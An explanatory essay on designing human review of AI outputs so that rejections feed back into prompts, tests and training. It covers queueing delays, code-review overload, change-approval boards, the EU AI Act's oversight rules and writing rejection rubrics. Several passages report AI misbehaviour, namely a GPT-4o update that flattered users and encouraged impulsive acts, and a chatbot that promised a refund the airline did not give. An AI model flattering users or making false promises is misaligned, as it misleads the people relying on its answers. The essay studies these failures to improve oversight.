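# Designing human review of AI outputs so that rejections improve the system

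## What happens when a person rejects an AI output

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks what an AI system has produced before anyone relies on it. Companies use it for customer emails, summaries, translations, computer code and most other things that a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text) can write. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a "human in the loop" similarly, saying that people keep the authority to decide because they review and approve an action before the system carries it out.

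When a reviewer rejects an AI output, nobody may use it as it stands. The reviewer often adds a correction, which is either an edited version or an instruction for fixing the draft. The rejection protects the person who would have received the bad output. Whether it also helps later recipients depends on what the reviewer records and whether anyone uses that record.

### A refund the shop does not give

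The running example and its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. An online shop uses an assistant built on a language model to draft 1,000 customer replies a week. Five reviewers each check 40 drafts a day, five days a week, so a person reads every draft before it goes out. At ten minutes a draft, each reviewer spends six hours and forty minutes a day checking, and the team spends about 167 hours a week.

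A customer asks to return a coat she bought in a sale. The AI's draft reply politely thanks her for her order and promises a full refund within five days, but the shop exchanges sale items and does not refund them. The reviewer replaces the promise with an offer to exchange the coat and sends the reply.

If the reviewer writes nothing down, the customer still gets a correct answer, but the assistant is unchanged. The next person with a sale coat will get a draft from the same model with the same instructions, so the false promise can easily come back. Because model output varies from run to run, the mistake will appear in only some drafts, and five reviewers working separately may each take it for a one-off. If 20 drafts a week contain it and the reviewers catch nine in ten, they stop 18 and let two through. After fifty weeks, they have rejected the same mistake 900 times, and 100 customers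 have received a promise the shop will not keep.

Now suppose the reviewer adds the line "promises refund on sale item; policy is exchange only". The customer gets the same reply, but at the end of the week, whoever maintains the assistant can find 18 rejections with the same reason and look for the cause. The returns policy in the assistant's instructions may predate the sale rule, in which case a few minutes of editing may fix the problem. Or the rule may be there and the model fails to apply it, which is harder to fix. The recorded reason doesn't settle which, but it gives the maintainer somewhere to look, which a count of rejections alone would not.

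The World Bank's *Reviewer Feedback System* describes a working tool that experts use to check language models' explanations of unusual movements in economic statistics. Reviewers approve or reject each case and can add a comment and a suggested correction. According to the documentation, without such a mechanism the system gets no feedback on its outputs, and nobody can measure accuracy or detect systematic errors.

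Air Canada's chatbot made a promise much like the shop's. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a traveller, Jake Moffatt, who asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but Air Canada gave no such refunds after travel. No employee reviewed the answer before Moffatt saw it, so nobody could reject it. The following February, an airline representative conceded that the wording was misleading and told Moffatt that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. That note might have helped later customers, but Moffatt still had to bring a claim. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

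### Prompts, evaluations, fine-tuning and rewards

"Update the chatbot" could mean several quite different jobs, and four terms are enough to tell them apart.

A prompt is the input that a model processes to generate an output. In the shop, each prompt contains the customer's message and some standing text, called "the instructions" here, in which the shop sets out the tone to use, the returns policy and the offers to avoid. *Feedback by Design* (2026) separates prompts from feedback by their timing. People use a prompt to prevent errors before the model acts, and they use feedback to judge the response afterwards. When a rejection is recorded, the shop can turn that feedback into part of a prompt.

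An evaluation, or "eval", is a systematic assessment of how a model or system performs, before or after its release. The shop could use a small one, a file of 200 customer messages, each with a check on the reply. Each message and its check make up a test. For the message about the sale coat, a reply passes if it offers an exchange and doesn't promise a refund. Someone runs the assistant on the whole file and counts the passes.

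Fine-tuning is further training, after the initial round, on additional data to adapt a model to a particular task. A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using examples. The shop could fine-tune a model on several thousand replies that its reviewers had corrected, and the model would then write differently even with the same prompt. Using a model leaves its weights unchanged, so a rejection does not change the model unless somebody later trains it on the result.

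A reward signal is a score that steers training. An accepted draft in the shop might score 1 and a rejected draft 0. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning uses reward signals. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them according to those signals, and then updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Large developers combine many signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the balance between them shapes the resulting model.

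### The four things a rejection can change

A rejection can change the rejected output, the instructions, the tests or the model's weights. The four compare roughly as follows for the invented shop.

| What changes | Speed | Cost | Reach | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This output | Minutes | Part of the ten-minute review | One customer | Easy until the reply goes out |
| The instructions | Hours to a day | A little staff time and a rerun of the tests | Every later draft, including drafts on other subjects | Restore the old wording |
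| The tests | Under an hour a case | Writing the case, then a small charge for each run | No draft directly, but every later version of the assistant | Delete or amend the case |
| The model's weights | Weeks | Preparing data, training, testing afresh | Every later draft, in ways that are hard to foresee | Return to the earlier model and lose the new one's other gains |

By its own account, OpenAI used three of the four to deal with sycophancy in GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. In late April 2025 it released an update that made the model markedly more eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions), which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous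 model, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI's existing evaluations had generally looked good, but its release process had none for sycophancy, and it started adding one only after the rollback.

Restoring the old weights took only a day, but it required a good earlier version and meant losing whatever else the update had improved. Making a better set of weights takes much longer. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Airbnb in which customer-support staff record, as they work, whether they adopted a suggested reply and why. Feeding those records into model updates cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks. In the company's pilot with US-based staff, the helpfulness of replies rose by 8.4% and the rate at which staff adopted them rose by 4.5%. These are Airbnb's own figures, but even by its account, retraining takes weeks in a system built to do it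 quickly.

A shop may not be able to fine-tune a model at all. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. A shop starting today would need another provider, or a model whose weights it can download and train itself. OpenAI is also shutting down its hosted evaluation product on November 30, 2026, which is a good reason for a shop to keep its tests in its own files.

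The prompt is the natural place to start. OpenAI's *Model optimization* advises developers that changing the prompt may be all they need to do, and that fine-tuning can be time-consuming. The refund rule also suits the prompt because the shop may change it next year. Updating the prompt would then mean editing a sentence, whereas a model trained on the old rule might need retraining. Fine-tuning makes more sense for stable behavior, such as using a consistent format.

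An instruction can affect many drafts besides the one that prompted it, so it can introduce new errors. If the maintainer responds to the coat case by adding "never promise a refund", the assistant may start refusing refunds for purchases that qualify. Reviewers will then reject those drafts for the opposite reason.

Tests guard against that sort of damage. A test is useful each time someone changes the system, though it improves no reply by itself and can look like paperwork to a busy team. OpenAI points out in its developer documentation that once a team has automated graders (programs that mark outputs), it can use them on any change to the prompt, the model's settings or the range of cases. The sale-coat test takes the shop perhaps half an hour to write, and the shop can then run it after next month's rewrite of the instructions and next year's change of model, even if everyone has forgotten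 the original error by then. *Model optimization* therefore starts its workflow with writing evaluations, before the prompt.

A stated reason can also improve the current output if the reviewer returns the draft to the model for another attempt. A reason such as "Sale items are exchange only" gives the model information it lacked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared revisions that models made with and without users' feedback, and the revisions with feedback fixed the targeted problem significantly more often. Where a model had failed to improve unaided, a second model acting as judge frequently failed to pick out the correct response. So, at least for faults of this kind, "try again" is a weak instruction, and asking another model whether the retry worked is a weak check.

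A system can use the same correction in more than one way. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a tool that writes running notes for support staff. When a staff member edits a note, the system saves the edit immediately and uses it in later prompts. A separate, slower process stores both versions of the note, checks the quality of the change with a language model and a sample of human reviews, and only then uses it to fine-tune the model. The designers added these checks because some edits reflect one person's taste or one unusual case. This seems right, because a correction should get more scrutiny before it is used if its effects are broader and harder to undo.

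### Reviewers and users who click thumbs down

Many AI products also collect verdicts from users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down resembles a reviewer's rejection, but users give it under different conditions. The shop employs its reviewers to judge every draft against its policies before a customer sees it. A user has already read the answer, has no duty to check it, and can choose whether to click.

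Few users rate AI outputs. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an AI coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Shop customers may behave differently, but at that rate a shop sending 1,000 replies a week would get six ratings, and those would not be a fair sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that people who leave ratings are self-selected and may favour exchanges that went notably well or badly. Microsoft's design guidance on user feedback also warns that users with moderate opinions stay silent.

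A bigger difficulty for the shop is that a click may not reflect whether the response was correct. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be annoyed by a correct response or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. The customer with the sale coat would be delighted to read that her refund was on its way, and if she clicked anything it would be thumbs up. A similar problem contributed to OpenAI's trouble. The April update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI observed that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers, and it believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

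Even so, the clicks are useful. OpenAI still holds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in the shop a complaint may be the only sign of the two false promises a week that reviewers miss. But a click doesn't include a reason, and the customer may not know the policy. It makes sense to send the exchange to a reviewer, who can check whether the reply was wrong or just unwelcome.

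## Giving reviewers a role that does more than delay

A reviewer who can reject a draft and explain why may help later customers as well as the present one. Many review jobs leave little room for that. A company automates a process, someone worries about mistakes, and the company adds a person at the end to approve whatever comes out, so customers wait for approval whether or not the review is useful. In IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*, Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at Stevens Institute of Technology, calls this placement a bit "pro forma" because the company wants to automate as much as possible and hasn't thought carefully about what people are good at.

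### How review shrinks to an approval

Suppose the shop's reviewers see the customer's message, the draft and two buttons. A reviewer who spots the refund promise on the sale coat can't see the assistant's instructions, so she doesn't know whether they contain the old returns policy or the model ignored the new one. Even if she guesses right, she can't edit the instructions, because another team maintains the assistant. Lindberg argues that people who validate an output need tools to inspect the process behind it, so they can form their own opinion.

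Her targets make this worse. Suppose an acceptable draft takes eight minutes to check and a bad one takes eighteen, because she has to write a correction. If one draft in five is bad, the average is the ten minutes assumed so far. On a normal day she rejects eight of her 40 drafts, which adds 80 minutes of work. A manager who counts only the drafts she checks gives her no credit for that time. If she accepted everything, she would finish 80 minutes early and the dashboard would show the same number.

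The reviewer also never hears what happened to her rejections. In the shop's unimproved version, the five reviewers stop 900 false refund promises in fifty weeks, about 180 each. By about the thirtieth, a sensible reviewer concludes that nobody reads her reasons and stops writing them.

So when the shop gets busier, she can either keep reading carefully while drafts pile up or approve faster.

### How quickly the queue grows

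A reviewer who averages ten minutes a draft can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If she receives 40, she has 80 minutes to spare, but some drafts will still wait, because customers write in bursts, some drafts take half an hour, and she can't use idle time to review drafts that haven't arrived yet. No draft would wait if one arrived every twelve minutes and each took exactly ten.

Queueing theory has a standard formula for this. It assumes one reviewer, random arrivals, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The mean wait before review begins is then

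ρ / (1 − ρ) × mean review time,

where ρ is the share of capacity in use. The fraction is the average number of drafts that a new arrival finds ahead of it, including the one on the reviewer's screen. At 40 drafts a day, ρ is 40/48 and the fraction is 5, so the mean wait is 50 minutes. At 46 a day the fraction is 23, and the mean wait is 230 minutes. The number of drafts has risen by 15% and the wait has more than quadrupled.

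| Drafts a day | Capacity in use | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 36 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 40 | 83% | 50 minutes |
| 44 | 92% | 110 minutes |
| 46 | 96% | 230 minutes |
| 47 | 98% | 470 minutes |

At 48 or more drafts a day, the backlog keeps growing, so there is no stable average wait. These are long-run figures in working time. If a reviewer starts with an empty queue and receives 46 drafts a day, the full delay would take weeks to build up, so a manager who checks after a few days may not see a problem. Steadier arrivals or more uniform drafts would shorten the waits, but they would still rise steeply near full capacity.

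Skimming greatly shortens the wait. If the reviewer with 46 drafts cuts her average review time from ten minutes to eight, the mean wait falls from 230 minutes to about 26. Customers get their replies sooner and her manager is pleased, but the waiting times don't show which errors she now misses.

Fewer bad drafts would also shorten the queue. Suppose the maintainer uses the recorded reasons to cut the share of bad drafts from one in five to one in ten. The average review drops from ten minutes to nine, because fewer drafts need a correction, and the mean wait at 46 drafts a day falls to about 56 minutes. That's longer than the wait with skimming, but the reviewer reads each draft as carefully as before and the assistant makes fewer mistakes. Time spent learning from rejections can therefore offset some of the delay it causes. But a team that has already fallen behind will find it hardest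 to spare that time.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

The fullest measurements of an overloaded review step come from software development. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they are merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company provided records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

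It reached the target in the tenth month. By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

These figures have circulated in the press, for example in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy*. They come from one company, and the headline drop understates the change because "human review" here includes clicking approve without commenting. He and colleagues counted reviews with written comments and approvals without comment separately. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests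 a month throughout and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, but the reviewers added almost all of their extra work in the form that takes the least effort.

The delays fit the queue calculation reasonably well. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times fell mainly because the company sent fewer pull requests through that kind of review. Late in the study, it also began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI check.

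The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but they note that the measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. A defender of the company could argue that much of the old review may have been a formality and that the company was right to drop it. To settle this, one would need to know how many errors the reviewers caught before and after, which nobody measured.

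The study's evidence is also stronger for AI's effect on output than for its effect on review. To estimate the effect on output, He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, using developers whose AI use hadn't changed to estimate the general trend. They could not do the same for review because the company has only one review system, so the review figures only describe what happened there. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets, so others may see smaller increases.

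Other software data are less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts produced it. AI-written work therefore doesn't automatically receive less human review, and the number of pull requests may matter more. Interviews with developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI review because pull requests are increasing, though the accompanying correlations can't establish the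 cause.

### Approval boards before AI

Software companies argued about approvals long before language models existed. Many required a change advisory board, a committee outside the team that wrote a change, to approve it before release. The board was supposed to make releases safer.

The research programme DORA tested that idea through surveys. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), which drew on almost 1,000 respondents, found that organisations that needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was linked to a lower change failure rate, meaning the share of releases that damage the service and need repair. They did find support for the idea that approval can backfire, because slower approval leads teams to save up changes and release them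 in large batches, which fail more often.

The 2.6 figure needs careful interpretation. DORA sorts organisations into performance groups partly by how quickly and how often they release software, so a process that slows releases will push an organisation towards the low group even if it does no other harm. The failure rate is better evidence because the boards were meant to prevent failures. But causation could also run from failures to boards, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals. All of the data also come from respondents' reports about their own workplaces.

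Earlier and later surveys mostly agree on the practical point. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery and had no correlation with the failure rate. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*), which is a stronger claim than correlations can support. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found the most effective change management at firms with more automated testing, less manual approval and more scope for employees to influence the process. In the survey reported in Forrester's *The New Change Management*, effective change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no correlation with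 it.

High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) describes a study by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes at financial firms. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes, and some firms' boards rejected nothing at all in 2019. Most of the changes may have been good, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that a board reviews badly. But a board that rejects nothing for a year hasn't shown that it can tell a bad change from a good one, and it has produced no rejections to learn from.

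DORA's explanation applies only partly to customer replies, because the shop doesn't save them up and send them in one risky batch, as can happen with software releases. Its point about distance still applies. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and that treating every change the same leaves reviewers too little attention for the risky ones. It recommends that the boards instead help teams improve the process and advise on the larger trade-offs, while colleagues close to the work and automated tests check individual changes. Unusually, the shop's reviewers can do both jobs, because they read the individual drafts and know better than anyone where the assistant goes wrong.

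### When a delay is worth having

Still, if a mistake can't be undone, an hour's delay may be the easiest protection available. Suppose the shop's assistant could also close customers' accounts and erase their order histories. A customer who asks for this in anger may write again twenty minutes later to take it back, and a reviewer who acts after an hour will see both messages. Travis Rehl, the technology chief of the consultancy Innovative Solutions, told IT Brew that automated processes need "healthy friction points". At his company, an AI tool drafts the description of what a client will receive, and someone on the sales team who knows the job must approve it.

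A review queue is a poor way to give customers time to reconsider. It delays a thank-you note as long as an account closure, the wait depends on how busy the day is, and the reviewer is under the most pressure when the most drafts are waiting. A fixed one-hour hold on account closures would give customers that time without taking any of the reviewer's attention.

Stopping a bad output is useful even when nobody learns from it, because the customer still gets a correct answer. At ten minutes a draft and one bad draft in five, the shop pays for 50 minutes of checking per bad draft stopped. That is worth paying if the draft would have promised a large refund or given dangerous advice about a product, but not if it only had a slightly clumsy greeting. A hospital or a bank could reasonably keep a review step that never improved its AI system, provided the reviewers catch the serious errors, though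 it would keep paying the same amount each year to catch the same errors.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law treats human review mainly as this kind of protection. The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing but would not normally include a shop's reply assistant. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

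The people who oversee a system must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
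- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate. Lawmakers deliberately built in a delay, which is understandable because a wrongful arrest is hard to undo.

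Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

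Nothing in Article 14 requires the provider or the user to feed a rejection back into the system, or to find out why an overseer keeps having to override the same error. The closest thing to a feedback duty is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to monitor how the system operates and, where relevant, inform the provider. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents. An ordinary wrong answer that a reviewer catches will often fall below those thresholds.

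Any company could borrow Article 26's requirement that deployers give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. That covers much of what the shop's reviewers lack. The Act is weaker on the working conditions that lead people to approve too easily. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. At ten minutes a draft, a reviewer with a quota of 46 has only 20 spare minutes in an eight-hour day. Even with excellent training on automation bias, she could feel pressed to approve the next draft quickly.

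### Four choices for the shop

The shop is legally free to choose how to organise review, so it has to decide where the reviewers sit, what they may change, how much time they get and what they hear back.

A reviewer at the end of the process should not be the only check. Whenever a draft mentions a refund, a simple program could look up the order and send the draft back if the customer bought a sale item. Reviewers would then spend their time on drafts that need judgement. They should also see the order, the relevant policy and the assistant's instructions next to the draft, so they can tell an outdated rule from one the model didn't follow. They should take drafts from one shared queue. With five separate queues at 40 drafts a day each, the mean wait is 50 minutes. If the reviewers share one queue under the same assumptions, it drops to about seven minutes, because no draft waits behind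 a slow case while another reviewer sits idle. The only drawback may be that some reviewers would miss working with their regular customers.

Deciding who may change the instructions is harder. If all five reviewers can edit them at will, the edits will soon contradict one another, and the assistant may refuse refunds it offered the day before. If only a distant technical team can edit them, a one-line correction may wait three weeks behind other work. A reasonable compromise is to let one reviewer, on a monthly rota, correct facts in the instructions, such as the returns policy, after rerunning the tests. Changes to the criteria should go to one named person who is responsible for the shop's policies and must reply within a set number of days. Everyone should understand how to get a change approved. In the 2019 survey, respondents who understood this were 1.8 times more likely to be in DORA's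 top group, although well-run organisations probably explain their processes better anyway.

Reviewers also need a version of the stop button. If three of them reject the same refund promise in one morning, any of them should be able to switch off AI drafts for refund questions until someone has looked into the cause. Staff would have to write those replies by hand for a day, which is a nuisance, but the pause would limit the damage and give the maintainer a good reason to fix the problem quickly.

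Time for analysis has to come out of the reading day, and the shop can calculate the effect in advance. Half an hour a day for each reviewer adds up to twelve and a half hours a week for the team and lowers each reviewer's daily capacity from 48 drafts to 45. With separate queues, the mean wait at 40 drafts a day per reviewer rises from 50 minutes to about 80. With a shared queue it would be about 13 minutes, so the shop could add the analysis and still have a shorter wait than it has now. At 46 drafts a day per reviewer, the shop would have to hire someone, read fewer drafts or give up the analysis. Most managers will be tempted to give up the analysis because no customer will complain about it that week. It's safer to schedule the half hour and set a daily target that allows for it.

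The target should cover more than speed. He and colleagues recommend that companies set goals for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which work may pass without a human reader, and keep track of what people no longer read. In the shop, a manager could count the reasons and corrections a reviewer records toward the day's work. She shouldn't reward the number of rejections, though, or reviewers will find fault with good drafts.

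Finally, reviewers should hear what their rejections changed. A short weekly note would do, provided it is specific: "You rejected 18 drafts that promised refunds on sale items. The instructions still had last year's policy. We corrected them on Tuesday, and you have rejected one such draft since." One good week doesn't prove that the error is gone, but reviewers can see that someone read their reasons. The note should also list the problems that nobody has fixed, and why. If a fault is waiting on the model's supplier, reviewers will want to know that before they explain it again.

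## Writing criteria for rejection

Reviewers who have the time and authority to reject a draft may still reject for different reasons. One may stop every reply that doesn't apologise, while another lets "we'll try to get you a refund" through because it isn't quite a promise. The maintainer who reads their notes can't tell whether the inconsistency comes from the assistant or the reviewers. The shop therefore needs criteria, which are conditions an output must meet, written so that two reviewers can apply them the same way. A rubric is the full set of criteria, with examples and rules for combining the criteria into a decision.

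A rubric written before the assistant goes live can miss faults that nobody has yet seen it make. A manager might require replies to be accurate, polite, helpful and under 150 words. If a draft then gives the sale rule correctly but leaves out the 30-day limit on exchanges, each reviewer has to decide alone whether that counts as inaccurate. The rubric may also cover faults that hardly ever occur, such as spelling mistakes.

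### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this problem among developers using EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built for writing automatic checks on a model's outputs. A language model suggests criteria, and the user edits them. The tool then generates several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short programs and some as instructions to a grading model. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the check that best matches those marks.

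Nine practitioners who had experience building on language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers supplied 100 tweets and a prompt that told a model to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities in each tweet and describe them. Seven participants started with criteria. The other two graded five to ten outputs first, and both found this useful. While grading, one of them discovered rules that the prompt didn't contain. Some who had started with criteria regretted it, and one thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

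Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. Two participants who had a criterion against hashtags meant different things by it. One wanted the model to ignore Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as "#Nike", while the other wanted Nike on the list without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check, which suited only one of them.

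Shankar and colleagues call this change "criteria drift". It happens because people work out the criteria they need for grading while they grade. The study is small, and its participants were all experienced developers who spent less than an hour on mostly the same task. Their criteria might have settled with another hour of grading. The researchers doubt this because participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, so a new model or prompt could make the criteria change again. That argument is reasonable, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test it.

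Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) later looked for drift more directly in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such experts' services. Each person wrote criteria for three prompts, first from the prompt alone and again after reading three model outputs. Five language models did the same. The people kept adding criteria as they noticed mistakes in the outputs. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling only after an output had recommended them.

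But reading outputs also drew the experts' attention away from other things. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions before seeing any outputs, and 0.6 afterwards. Their criteria about understandable wording went from none to an average of 4.2. Experts, lay users and models all began to favour features that the outputs happened to have, such as bullet points. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that some of this drift may be overfitting, where people adjust their standard to whatever the model produces. So a shop that took its criteria only from outputs could end up with a rubric about layout.

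Other researchers have tried to automate part of this work. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, again found that practitioners discovered criteria piecemeal, and built Attune, a tool that compares records and proposes criteria based on their differences. *RubricCraft* (2026) goes further and replaces a person's grades with the points on which several attempts at the same task differ. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) gives a reason for caution. When models clarified rubrics without any human grades, automated judges agreed more with each other but no more with people.

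EvalGen's own tests also support keeping people involved. On a task of writing product descriptions, four checks based on criteria people chose caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic tool caught 49%. Both sets of checks had a false rejection rate of 39%. This evidence is modest, because the two did equally well on a medical task and the researchers themselves chose the criteria and graded the outputs.

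### From a first batch to a draft rubric

The shop can start by having its five reviewers check their usual 200 drafts on a Monday without a rubric, using the shop's policies and their own judgement. For each draft they reject, they write one sentence about what is wrong with it. If one draft in five is bad, they will have 40 sentences by the evening without reading any extra drafts.

On Tuesday they sort the sentences. Some are nearly criteria already, such as "promises refund on sale item". Seven just say "the reply is unhelpful", so the reviewers reopen those drafts and ask what would have made each one acceptable. Three promised refunds that the shop doesn't give, two ignored the second of two questions, and one told the customer to ring a phone line that closed last year. Nobody can now tell what was wrong with the last one. "Unhelpful" had covered several faults, which have different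 causes and need different fixes.

For the three refund drafts, the reviewers write the criterion "The reply states a refund right that the policy does not give." A reviewer can check this against the order and the policy without judging how helpful the reply feels. The reviewers add three examples, all about a coat from the sale.

| Example | What the draft tells the customer | Decision |
|---|---|---|
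| Passing | "We can't refund sale items, but we'd be glad to exchange the coat." | Accept on this criterion |
| Failing | "You will receive a full refund within five days." | Reject |
| Borderline | "You may be able to get a refund once we've inspected the coat." | Reject, because no inspection could lead to a refund |

Two reviewers would pass the borderline draft because "may" doesn't guarantee a refund, and three would reject it. The person responsible for the shop's policies rules that it fails, because a customer could reasonably post the coat back expecting a refund. The ruling and the reason both go into the rubric, so that reviewers can apply the reason to the next draft that offers to "see what we can do about a refund". They can also use it to judge when a hedge is right. For example, "may" is accurate if the policy makes refunds on worn shoes depend on inspection.

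The physicians who wrote criteria for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) matched the wording to the strength of the evidence. They treated "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" as different claims.

Examples in the criteria should be short and written by a person. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that brief, relevant examples brought a grading model's verdicts closer to people's, while having a language model expand the criteria reduced agreement by 15–20%. The experiment tested automated grading, but a person with ten minutes to review each draft also has reason to prefer a short rubric.

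Monday's drafts won't contain every possible fault. A fault that appears in one draft in 500 has about a two in three chance of being absent from a batch of 200. If that fault is asking customers to email their card details, the shop needs a criterion for it before it appears. The person responsible for policies should therefore list the conditions that follow from law and policy before Monday, and keep the list from the reviewers until they have sorted their sentences. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, experts thought of many knowledge-based criteria before they saw any outputs, so it makes sense to write such criteria down before reading the drafts.

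Next, all five reviewers separately grade the same 30 drafts from Monday, half of which they had rejected. Grading a draft without writing corrections takes about eight minutes, so the team spends 20 hours in total, which takes up a little over a week and a half of their daily half-hours for analysis. Where the reviewers disagree, they work out whether the wording is imprecise, somebody lacked information, or they want different things from a reply. Only the policy owner can settle the last kind of disagreement. Similarly, two of the clinical benchmark's 14 clinicians adjudicated disputed criteria.

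Then they revise the criteria, which usually become longer at this stage. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that experts' criteria became more descriptive as they reviewed them. They should also remove some criteria. The clinicians merged or split overlapping criteria so that nobody scored the same medical claim twice, and one of Attune's users deleted a criterion that applied to only one of her leases. The team tries the revised rubric on 30 fresh drafts. Once a round brings no new criteria and few disputes, the shop freezes the rubric as version 1.

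Evidence that a carefully revised rubric improves the final result is harder to find. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which teaching assistants gave 354 economics students feedback with or without suggestions from a language model. Students revised their essays better when their assistants had the suggestions, and the researchers partly credit rubrics that the instructors had refined over several rounds. But both groups of assistants used the same rubrics, so the trial can't isolate the rubrics' effect.

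### HealthBench's 48,000 criteria

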